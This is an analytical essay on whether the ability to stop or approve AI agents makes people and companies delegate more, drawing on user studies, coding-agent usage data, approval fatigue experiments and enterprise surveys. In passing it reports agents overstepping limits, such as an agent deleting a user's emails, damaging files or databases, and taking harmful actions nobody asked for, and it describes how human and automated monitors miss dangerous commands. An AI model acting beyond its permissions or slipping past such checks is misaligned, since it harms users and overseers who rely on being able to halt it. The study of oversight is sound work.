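Using people's secrets reduced trust less when the agent asked for confirmation selectively. Among participants who approved every message, trust in the indiscreet agent was 0.88 points lower on a seven-point scale than trust in the agent that knew only harmless facts. Among those whose agent asked selectively, the difference was 0.16 points. Participants with the indiscreet agent also trusted it more and worried less about privacy when it asked selectively than when they approved every message. Their willingness to use it was 0.67 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. More trust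 does not necessarily lead to more use, and vendors earn money only from use.

These results describe selective confirmation when it works, because Zhang and colleagues replaced 11 participants whose agent had missed something sensitive and had never asked for confirmation at the right moment.

Participants who could only watch the agent trusted it about as much, and were about as willing to use it, as participants who approved every message. This doesn't clearly count against the premise that people delegate more when they keep control, because those who only watched were also spared every interruption, which may have made up for their lack of control. To separate these effects, the experiment would have needed another group, whose agent sent messages without asking but stopped when told to, since this is the kind of agent the commercial argument is about.

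Participants also often misjudged what their agent was doing and how much control they had over it. Of those with the indiscreet agent, 37% did not notice that it was using facts they had marked as secret. Of those who noticed and could edit, 89% removed at least one secret, so the main problem was failing to notice. Among participants who had no control over an indiscreet agent, 42% still reported feeling in control of it.

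Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, the agent that had deleted Yue's emails, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without showing the student the message first. On five-point scales, students trusted the agent least on this task, at 3.10, and their wish to be asked first was strongest, at 4.65. For the other four tasks, trust ranged from 3.80 to 3.95, and the wish to be asked ranged from 2.40 to 2.85.

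Pochampally and colleagues had designed a different task to have the highest stakes, in which the agent worked out which version of an assignment to hand in. But the student could check that answer before submitting anything, while the email reached another person immediately and couldn't be taken back. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases in which an agent competently does something the user would not have authorised. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

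Students may have trusted the agent less on this task partly because the email was worse. They rated its success at 3.70, compared with 4.30 or more on the other tasks. The study also varied the task, not the level of control, so it can't show that a preview would have led students to delegate more. When asked about safeguards, though, 15 of the 20 students said they wanted better previews and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. A stop button would have been little use here because sending an email takes only a moment.

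A larger survey found a similar wish to hand over much of the work and keep some of the decisions. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about 45 tasks, from booking travel to emotional support, with each person judging nine. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. When people who wanted some help described how the AI should work, they asked it to carry out the task or take an action for them in 48% of answers, and to assist or work alongside them in 66%. They asked for both in about a quarter. Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy". One respondent, for example, wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming any.

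Only 8.8% of these answers explicitly asked to keep the right to review, approve or override what the AI did. People may have taken that right for granted, or not thought of it. Nearly everyone picks control when researchers list it as an option, as at SAP's workshop, but few mention it when they describe an agent in their own words.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked what people would pay. The median was $10 for a single use and $5 a month for a subscription, and almost three in ten answers were zero. People were more likely to pay if they trusted the AI, expected it to save them money or wanted it to do more of the task. They were not asked whether they would pay more for an agent they could control. Control might still make people more willing to pay by raising their trust. But the link between trust and payment comes from comparing people who already trusted AI to different degrees, and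 when Zhang and colleagues raised trust by changing the control, they found no clear rise in willingness to use the agent.

### What people say and what they choose

Users in the SAP study may well have meant it when they said they wanted control, but by control they mostly meant understanding the agent's work and having the last word on it. Paimann and colleagues counted all three features of their screens as forms of human control. The details and the warning, which both help a person make an informed decision, did very well, while the ability to halt the agent did badly. The workshop and the conjoint experiment also had separate samples, so nobody is known to have praised control and then ignored it when they had to choose.

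Following the same people gives better evidence of a gap between what they say they prefer and what they do. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied eight chess players who each played a game jointly with an AI partner. On every turn, one partner named the type of piece to move and the other chose the move, and the player decided who did which. Before the game, seven of the eight said they would rather name the piece if their partner was of similar strength, but only three behaved during the game as they had said they would. Over 381 turns, the players took each role about equally often and switched roles on about a third of turns.

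Eight players are too few to prove much, and neither role resembles a stop control. But the switching suggests that people want different amounts of control at different moments, depending on how hard the position is and what the AI has just done. A survey of people's general preferences will miss this. A stop control fits this pattern fairly well, since people can leave it alone until they want it.

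The experiments by Schaap and colleagues seem to show a different gap, since having the final say mattered slightly when people imagined investing but had no detectable effect when the money was real. However, the first effect was so small that the second experiment might have missed one of the same size by chance. The results therefore don't prove that the wish for control disappears once money is involved. In the experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, which also involved money, people still kept decisions that they would have done better to hand over.

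Surveys are therefore a poor basis for forecasting what a vendor could earn from offering a stop control. Records of how people use real agents avoid some of these problems.

### Blame for having the control

People sometimes say they would pay extra for control. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, studied machines with a manual mode, which lets a person take over. According to Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, a summary of the research, the researchers offered 97 Americans a hypothetical choice between two self-driving cars that were the same except that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more. Most people wanted the manual mode, even though the car drove much better by itself.

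This result is more encouraging for the commercial argument than the SAP result, but a manual mode offers more than a stop does because it lets the driver finish the trip instead of being stranded. For the database company, the equivalent would be an engineer who can finish the agent's migration by hand.

The same research gives customers a reason not to want the control. Arnestad and colleagues told 136 Norwegians about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Half learned that the car had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. They condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable than the other half did. Both groups still assigned more liability to the manufacturer than to the owner. The pattern was the same in stories about a robot surgeon, an AI that read X-rays and an AI that picked stocks.

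In a further experiment, 454 Americans considered a scenario in which a self-driving car injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, respondents were more inclined to think the car's user had caused the accident and to imagine how the user could have prevented it. Both responses were associated with more blame. Respondents blamed the user even when they knew that the AI was less likely than a human to make a mistake.

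People can be blamed in this way even when they had no time to use the control. The engineers at PocketOS could not have stopped their agent within nine seconds, but a customer who knew about a stop button might still blame them for not pressing it.

The earlier model can show when this would matter. Suppose a company has 1,000 at risk and takes extra blame whenever it has a stop but fails to use it in time. If the company catches trouble 80% of the time, the stop gains it 24.2 per task, and the blame would have to cost about 2,000 per failure to cancel that gain. If it catches trouble only 40% of the time, the stop gains it 7.1, and blame costing about 230 per failure would be enough. Blame therefore cancels the benefit most easily for inattentive customers, who already have the least reason to pay for a stop.

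By contrast, if a manual mode moves some of the blame from the manufacturer to the owner, a vendor can benefit from offering one even if customers can hardly ever use it in time. The participants were members of the public judging invented stories, and a court or an insurer might divide the liability differently. Still, this possibility would weaken the commercial argument for reliable control, because the vendor would benefit from the appearance of control and gain nothing more by making the control reliable.

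Other research suggests that the extra blame depends on the person's role. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about cases in which two drivers shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. If only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. If a human and a machine both made errors, people blamed the human more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that this held even when the human was only the secondary driver. By contrast, Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* looked at humans and machines that acted independently. In two of its studies, people blamed whichever one broke the rules, and blamed humans and machines about equally. A person who supervises a machine, as someone a company keeps at the stop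 button does, may therefore be blamed more than one who merely works beside it.

Business users may mind this less than car owners. In the SAP study, people said they needed to remain responsible for decisions, especially where a company has to keep records for auditors. The warning that reminded them of their responsibility made them more likely to choose a screen, but it also told them which recommendations to doubt, which is useful even to someone who would rather not be responsible. In the car experiments, one group chose the cars and another judged the crashes, so it is unclear whether buyers would still pay 10% more for a manual mode if they expected to be blamed for not using it.

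## What users of coding agents approve, interrupt and leave running

Programmers were among the first heavy users of agents, and the companies that sell coding agents keep records of each session. These records have a big advantage over the experiments because the users are doing real work and have to live with the results. The records show that as users gain experience, they stop approving individual actions but interrupt the agent more often.

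### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, where the agent never had to wait for permission, and the share rose to over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so people had to change a setting to turn the prompts off.

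Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

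We would expect this if people give up approvals because they know they can interrupt, as the premise about delegation implies. But both figures are averages for users with a given amount of experience, so they don't show that the interruptions happened in sessions on auto-approve. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. And some of the new interruptions may replace old refusals, since someone who gets a prompt can stop the agent by answering no, while someone on auto-approve has to interrupt it.

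The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before that. Part of the rise in auto-approve could therefore come from which users stayed, rather than from users changing their habits.

People also let the agent work for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic found that the growth was steady and did not jump when a new model came out. It takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also gaining trust and attempting more ambitious tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The median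 turn lasted only about 45 seconds throughout, so people usually delegated very little at a time.

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. These were the most common reasons:

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
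| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

People mostly interrupt coding agents to steer them. Preventing damage is not among the top five reasons, although some of the corrections probably did prevent damage. The earlier model of a stop's value counted only the losses it prevents, so it left out the time a user saves by redirecting an agent that has misunderstood the task. Saving this time could be worth more to a vendor than preventing rare disasters, since experienced users interrupt about one turn in eleven. But an ordinary interrupt key is enough to redirect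 an agent that is editing the wrong file, so customers who value interrupting for this reason have not shown that they would pay for an agent that never resists being stopped.

Frequent interruptions can also mean that customers are unhappy. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied real users' coding sessions, using an AI model to rate how successful each one was. It reports that 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or higher. In the 50 lowest-rated sessions, users often interrupted and ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. Vendors therefore can't assume that a rise in interruptions means customers are becoming more comfortable with delegation.

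The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only about a tenth of its stops were requests for approval, so it would still pause fairly often if a vendor removed them.

Better agents may also reduce the need to intervene. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A vendor could therefore spend money on making an agent that people need to stop less often, instead of on a better way to stop it.

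### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. In a post published in August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggested that many are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, which can't get tired, also approves about 99% of the actions it reviews.

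An experiment in the same Anthropic post is more convincing. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's second AI model, which checks actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

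Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts. This decline is better evidence of fatigue than the 97% approval rate is.

Testers also caught very little that the automated check missed. They refused only 6 commands that the check let through, while the check blocked 800 that a tester approved. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

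The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. An engineer responsible for a company's live database would probably pay more attention. Anthropic also ran the comparison to support a change to its own product. Willison, who agrees that constantly asking people to approve actions does not make them safe, pointed out that the check would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

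Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. About 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes. If people kept manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would look worse even if approval helped.

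Researchers outside the vendors have found similar lapses of attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the danger is apparently not enough to make people read the prompts.

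Fatigue may affect code review too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes submitted by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on individual lines. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects over the same period. Some reviewers may have correctly learned to trust the agents, but fatigue would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less.

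Prompts are not always the worst option, though. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote their own policies in advance. The policies blocked less overreach than the other two methods. Even so, people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

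These results suggest that the 20 prompts in the earlier model cost more than they save. The customer with 3,000 at risk still expected to lose 47.4 after using the stop, and the prompts cost 40. If people catch only 13.6% of the danger, the prompts save that customer about 6. A customer would need about 18,600 at risk for the prompts to save as much as they cost, and at that level of risk the customer should not use the agent at all.

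The experiment did not measure d, the chance in the model that a person notices trouble and presses stop. Someone watching an agent can see the consequences of its actions, and may spot a problem that is hard to see in a single command. But the testers had the dangerous command in front of them and were asked about it. If most people miss it even then, the 80% chance of noticing trouble used in the model may be optimistic, at least for people who have been at the screen for hours.

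Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposes before editing any files, according to Anthropic's August post. A rejection often just means that the user wants a better plan, since Anthropic's documentation describes the option as staying in planning mode and telling the agent what to change. The rejection rate still suggests that users read and evaluate the plans.

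Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, helps explain the difference. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users decide what to do when they review a plan, and usually how to do it when they answer a permission prompt. Users who approve a hundred commands with little scrutiny may therefore still want the agent to pause once before it starts.

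### What people do to avoid being asked

Many users take steps to avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. It also reported that 62% of users had either used this mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. About half of command-line users had written their own rule to allow some commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

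OpenAI has seen the same behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues write that approval requests frustrate users, some of whom switch to a mode with no enforced restrictions. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with the word "python", which lets an agent run nearly any program. When an automated reviewer handles approval requests, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The automated reviewer refused 7 of those actions, and the agent had to stop and ask the user about only 3.

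This is the best evidence that users prefer agents that don't pause for permission, because it records what people do at some risk to their own work. It is weaker evidence that they want no oversight. Salerno and colleagues cite a comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between burdensome approvals and automated decisions they can't inspect or control well. After interviewing 18 practitioners and surveying 115 more, they conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that designers should not treat it as a stable preference.

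*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them (28%), the user had bypassed prompts by turning on auto-approve. That is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts, which is a quarter. The comparison is rough because the reports cover other circumstances and probably other kinds of users, but they don't show that auto-approve made damage more likely. In 31 of the 290 reports, some of which also involved auto-approve, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge what the command would do to the files.

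Fewer interruptions may also mean more output. Anthropic says that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). If auto mode caused the whole difference, 20 developers using it would ship as many pull requests as 25 working with prompts. Few companies would give up that much output for a safeguard that catches one dangerous command in seven.

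But the adopters chose to use auto mode, and people keen on a new feature may already have been more productive with agents. Anthropic does not say whether they shipped more before they switched. Pull requests also vary in size and quality, and someone who leaves an agent running may simply produce more of them. Anthropic is reporting on its own product and benefits if people use it more. A better test would compare output before and after a firm switched everyone at once, as Garner Health did with all 550 employees. That would at least avoid self-selection by enthusiasts.

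Even if the 25% is accurate, it measures the burden of approval prompts and isn't evidence against a stop control, because people in auto mode can still interrupt the agent.

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default. The change reached Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026 (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through a cloud provider could at first choose whether to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to review it. Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code then made auto mode the default on every plan and provider for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's documentation. That version was out by 28 September (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Code Modes Compared*). Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start with manual approval, and administrators elsewhere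 can turn auto mode off.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so the firm with the live database would be ignoring that advice if it relied on auto mode alone.

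The new default makes later usage data harder to interpret. People on auto-approve in February had changed a setting to get it, while someone who uses auto mode today may never have thought about the setting. The share of users who switch back to manual approval, especially after an agent has damaged something, would now be more informative.

The automated check uses extra computing, and in August Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on most of its subscription plans for it. A vendor that gives away a safety feature earns nothing from it directly, but may still gain if people use the agent more or are less likely to leave. In the competitive version of the earlier model, vendors gained from stop controls only through extra use.

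### Agents that ask questions

A clarifying question differs from a permission prompt because the agent may be unable to do the job properly without an answer. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such questions can help. It used 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a client, simulated by another AI model, before writing any code. After that it had to work alone.

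| Share of projects that passed every test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

These gains are very large, but the study's design favours asking questions. The requests left out details that the tests checked, and the simulated client had all the answers and never lost patience. A user who writes a complete request would gain much less. Li and colleagues also did not measure whether clients were satisfied.

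All the questions came before the coding began, so the client could answer them and then leave. This matters for the commercial argument because an agent that asks early can still offer hours of uninterrupted work afterwards. Asking early also seems to suit real projects fairly well. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, Li and colleagues found that an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request had come up within the first quarter of the conversation.

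Agents benefit less from asking users questions when the questions are bad. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users with different personalities. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% concerned something the user had left out. Another 53% asked about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to the requirements. On the same tasks, four models did better in runs where they asked a question than in runs where they didn't, and five did worse. The simulated users contributed to the problem because 9% of their answers contradicted the task.

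Fewer experiments have tested whether real people like being asked questions. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), 33 people with programming experience each worked on one task with one of three agents. The researchers had trained one agent to ask useful questions, and it asked in 98% of cases, compared with 35% for the other two. Participants said it asked about the right number of questions 79% of the time, and often complained that the others asked too few. Some still found its questions excessive or generic. With about 11 people per agent, the study is weak evidence, but it suggests that programmers don't always prefer an agent that asks nothing.

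A larger experiment, on tasks other than programming, compared checks during the work with a single check at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. A mathematical model timed the agent's pauses to minimise the total time. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the version with pauses, and they finished about 13.5% faster with it. Only a minority felt the pauses disrupted their work.

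When the agent made its mistake early, the pauses cut the total time by about 29%, because people caught the error before the agent had built on it, but when the mistake came late, they made the task about 4.5% longer. The agent made a mistake in six of each participant's seven trials, so someone whose agent rarely fails would still be interrupted but would miss most of the time savings.

In an earlier part of the same study, Zhou and colleagues had eight people try three commercial agents, one of which let them take over while it was working. Six of the eight said that being able to take over still left them unsure when to check. They had to either keep watching or risk missing a mistake. When an agent never pauses, the user has to notice every mistake, and some people find that more tiring than a few well-timed pauses.

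Results still matter most to how people judge an agent. In *TOM-SWE* (2025), whether a coding agent had solved the task accounted for 55% of the variation in satisfaction scores. Some failed attempts still scored well, and the researchers concluded from 44 of them that the scores reflected how well the agent had gone about the work. A vendor should probably let its agent ask when the answer is likely to change the result, and otherwise leave the user alone. Auto mode goes somewhat further, because according to Anthropic's documentation it also nudges the agent to keep working without clarifying questions unless the user's instructions rely on them. People who turn it on to escape permission prompts may therefore miss some questions they would have been glad to answer.

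### Would people delegate less without a stop?

Every Claude Code user can interrupt the agent, so the usage data include nobody who couldn't. These users delegate more to it over time. That fits the premise that people delegate more to an agent they can stop, but it would also happen if they had seen the agent succeed or grown tired of approval prompts. Neither of Anthropic's data sets separates these explanations.

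People delegate most when they are least able to stop the agent, which also casts doubt on whether the ability to stop it is their main reason for delegating. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines records of Claude Code sessions at the analytics company's clients with data on the code they produced. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted about 94 minutes or more. In 83% of those, a person was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary short turns.

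The long turns produced about 11 times as many merged pull requests as the short ones. But the median turn lasted only a minute, so the agent probably produced less per minute in the long turns, and Jellyfish Research found that some long runs consisted mostly of waiting for tests to finish. Long runs save the customer people's time because nobody is watching them.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes even heavier use. By May 2026, about a quarter of a sample of individual Codex users had given it at least one task that an AI model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Inside OpenAI, users at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day across several agents at once. That equals two and a half agents working around the clock, which no one could supervise closely. Nuro, a customer in Anthropic's August post, runs research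 agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning.

In the earlier model, a stop is worth almost nothing to someone who is asleep when things go wrong. These users delegate anyway, so something else must make delegation acceptable to them. It may be the pull request, because new code does not enter the product until somebody merges it. Nuro also has the automated check, which works at night.

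Most of what people delegate is also reversible. When Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex ones. Claude made these judgements from limited context and tended to overestimate human involvement. Still, the pattern suggests people rely heavily on being able to fix things afterwards. This is easier with software than with most work because programmers can test code and restore old versions. Anthropic warns that the shift away from approvals may be slower in other fields.

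When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, most wanted reliable work. More than half of the responses also called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, which is some support for the general idea that control encourages delegation. But limits on what an agent can reach and ways to undo its work protect a user who is away, while a stop button does not. Observability makes a stop button more useful, but business users in the SAP experiment valued observability far more than the button itself, and more than anything else they were offered.

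The same survey suggests that people don't weigh up each task as the earlier model assumes. The model predicts that people will delegate less when there is more to lose, so autonomy should depend heavily on the activity. Wu and colleagues found that autonomy varied more between developers than between activities. A better way to stop agents might therefore change cautious developers' behaviour a good deal and have little effect on those who already let their agents do almost anything.

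Heavy delegation could also make the ability to stop an agent less useful over time. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people built part of a website either with an agent that wrote the code or with a chatbot that left them to write it. They preferred the agent and did better on the initial task with it, but understood the code less well. Someone who doesn't understand the code is less likely to notice that the agent is ruining it.

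None of this rules out the premise. A company might never start an overnight run if it believed it couldn't stop the agent in the morning. A vendor could test a smaller version of the question without removing anyone's ability to stop an agent. It could give a random half of its users a more reliable stop, such as one that also halts every subagent and undoes unfinished changes, and make sure they know about it. The premise would gain real support if those users then gave their agents wider permissions or more valuable work than the other half did.

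## What companies let agents do and whether they can halt them

A company that lets an agent pay suppliers or change live systems risks a lot more than a programmer who turns off permission prompts, since the programmer mostly risks their own work. Surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies don't insist on a working way to stop agents before letting them do such things. The commercial argument depends on whether those companies would delegate more if they had one, and the surveys provide much less evidence about that.

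### What companies delegate

The most detailed survey comes from EY, an accounting and consulting firm, and Oxford Economics, a research company. According to GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026), between 17 July and 19 August 2026 they questioned 1,754 senior people with some responsibility for AI (1,606 top executives and 148 government officials). The respondents worked in 25 countries, for organisations that already used agents and had annual revenue or budgets of at least $250 million ($1 billion in large markets such as the US and Japan).

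| What the organisation lets agents do | Share |
|---|---|
| Internal work, such as finding and summarising documents | 83% |
| Work that involves customers | 60% |
| Make or approve material business decisions, such as hiring or procurement | 41% |
| Start financial transactions | 21% |
| Sign contracts | 19% |

Companies are less likely to let agents act alone when mistakes would be more serious, which is roughly what the earlier model predicts. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but had people review riskier ones, and only 13% let them run fully autonomously. Companies seem to consider the stakes more than the individual developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, whose habits varied more by person than by activity.

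The pattern could also exist because agents are best at finding and summarising documents. The EY figures don't measure how much a company delegates, so a company that lets one agent approve small purchases counts towards the 41% just as much as one whose agents do all its hiring.

Vanson Bourne, a market research firm, surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that 54% to 59% of them, depending on the type of AI, said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. The types included chatbots and predictive analytics as well as more agent-like tools, so the figures don't measure agents alone. The article names no sponsor for the survey, but it quotes the chief executive of Avanade,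 an IT consultancy.

### What companies can stop

International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026) highlights an EY survey in which only 46% of chief executives said their organisation could shut an agent down immediately. The figure was 67% for other top executives and 65% for the whole sample. Chief executives may know less about a control that somebody else operates, in which case the 46% is too low, or their colleagues may be too confident. EY measured what executives believe and didn't test how quickly anyone could halt an agent.

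Two other surveys produced much lower figures. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, ran one for Cequence Security, as TechInformed reports. Salt Security (2026) published the other in October. Cequence and Salt both sell products for securing agents, so they benefit if companies think their own controls are inadequate. EY has a similar but weaker interest because it sells advice on AI governance.

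| Survey | Respondents | What they said their organisation could do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY and Oxford Economics | 1,754 senior leaders | Halt an agent or revoke its access immediately | 65% |
| EMA for Cequence | 202 IT and security decision-makers | Detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, by automated means | 32% |
| Salt Security | More than 380 technology and security professionals | Automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly in production | 17.5% |

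These numbers are consistent, because a company whose engineer can revoke a password in seconds would answer yes to EY and no to Salt. EY's question is the most relevant to the commercial argument because it covers a person's ability to halt an agent, including by revoking its access. The other two questions cover automated systems that intervene when nobody is watching, which matter more for overnight runs.

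Most of Salt's respondents could intervene only by hand or by taking the whole application offline. In the earlier model, a mistaken halt loses only the gain from the agent's task. But taking an application offline also cuts off everyone else using it, so staff will hesitate to stop the agent, perhaps for too long.

Many companies that can stop an agent would not know when to do it. In EY's survey, 44% of organisations could stop an agent but had no way to detect out-of-control behaviour before it caused harm. If that is a share of the whole sample, only about 21% could both stop an agent and detect such behaviour in time. EY concludes that a stop is useless if nobody knows when to use it, which is also what the earlier model implies.

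Companies also overestimate their own controls. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said new agents received just the access their task required. Another 38% gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. If executives are as optimistic about halting agents as about limiting their access, the true share that can halt one is below 65%.

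Survey sponsors can also make the results sound worse than they are. Salt asked whether an agent had done something in the past 12 months that the organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize", and reports on its website that this happened at half of organisations. According to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026), the 49.8% who answered yes include people who only suspected it.

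### Do companies hold back because they lack a stop?

Everyone in EY's sample used agents, and about 35% did not report being able to halt one immediately, so companies clearly don't always require a stop before using agents. Companies may not much care whether they can halt an agent, or those without a stop may be keeping their agents away from anything dangerous and would give them more to do if they had one. In the second case, the commercial argument is right about those companies.

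The overall percentages don't show whether the organisations that let agents do risky work can halt them. Since 65% of organisations can halt an agent and only 41% let agents make material decisions, all of the 41% could have a stop, or many could lack one.

The deciding statistic would be how much companies delegate to agents, broken down by whether they can halt them. For example, 21% of the organisations EY surveyed let agents make financial transactions. If being able to halt agents makes no difference, that share will be about 21% whether or not organisations can halt theirs. If companies insist on being able to halt an agent before they let it handle money, the share will be about 32% among those that can and zero among those that can't. EY asked the same people both questions, so it could calculate the real figures from its existing data.

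EY did publish a breakdown by a stricter standard, which it calls the "agentic chain of control". To meet it, an organisation must:

- monitor most or all of its agents continuously and be able to produce a log of what each one did;
- detect a runaway agent before it affects money or operations;
- have a set procedure for stopping a wrong action and reversing it.

Only 26% of organisations met the monitoring condition, 11% could also detect a runaway agent in time, and 6% (105 organisations) met all three conditions. These 105 gave their agents considerably more authority than the rest did. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) is the source for the figures on acting without prior approval.

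| | Full chain of control | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Let agents start financial transactions | 39% | 20% |
| Let agents handle regulatory filings | 41% | 20% |
| Willing to let agents handle transactions without prior human approval | 54% | 33% |
| Willing to let agents handle filings without prior human approval | 46% | 24% |
| Name time or cost savings among the main benefits | 64% | 39% |

This is some of the best evidence that customers delegate more when they have control. Companies' willingness to skip prior approval is especially relevant because it suggests that they treat monitoring and reversal as a substitute for it. The gap for financial transactions is also too large to be due to chance in a small sample. If the sample were random, the true gap would probably be between about 9 and 29 percentage points.

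Differences between industries explain only part of the 19-point gap. Banks were about twice as common among the 105 as among the others, and they have obvious reasons to let agents move money. But even if every bank allowed this and no other organisation did, the extra banks would account for only about 7 points.

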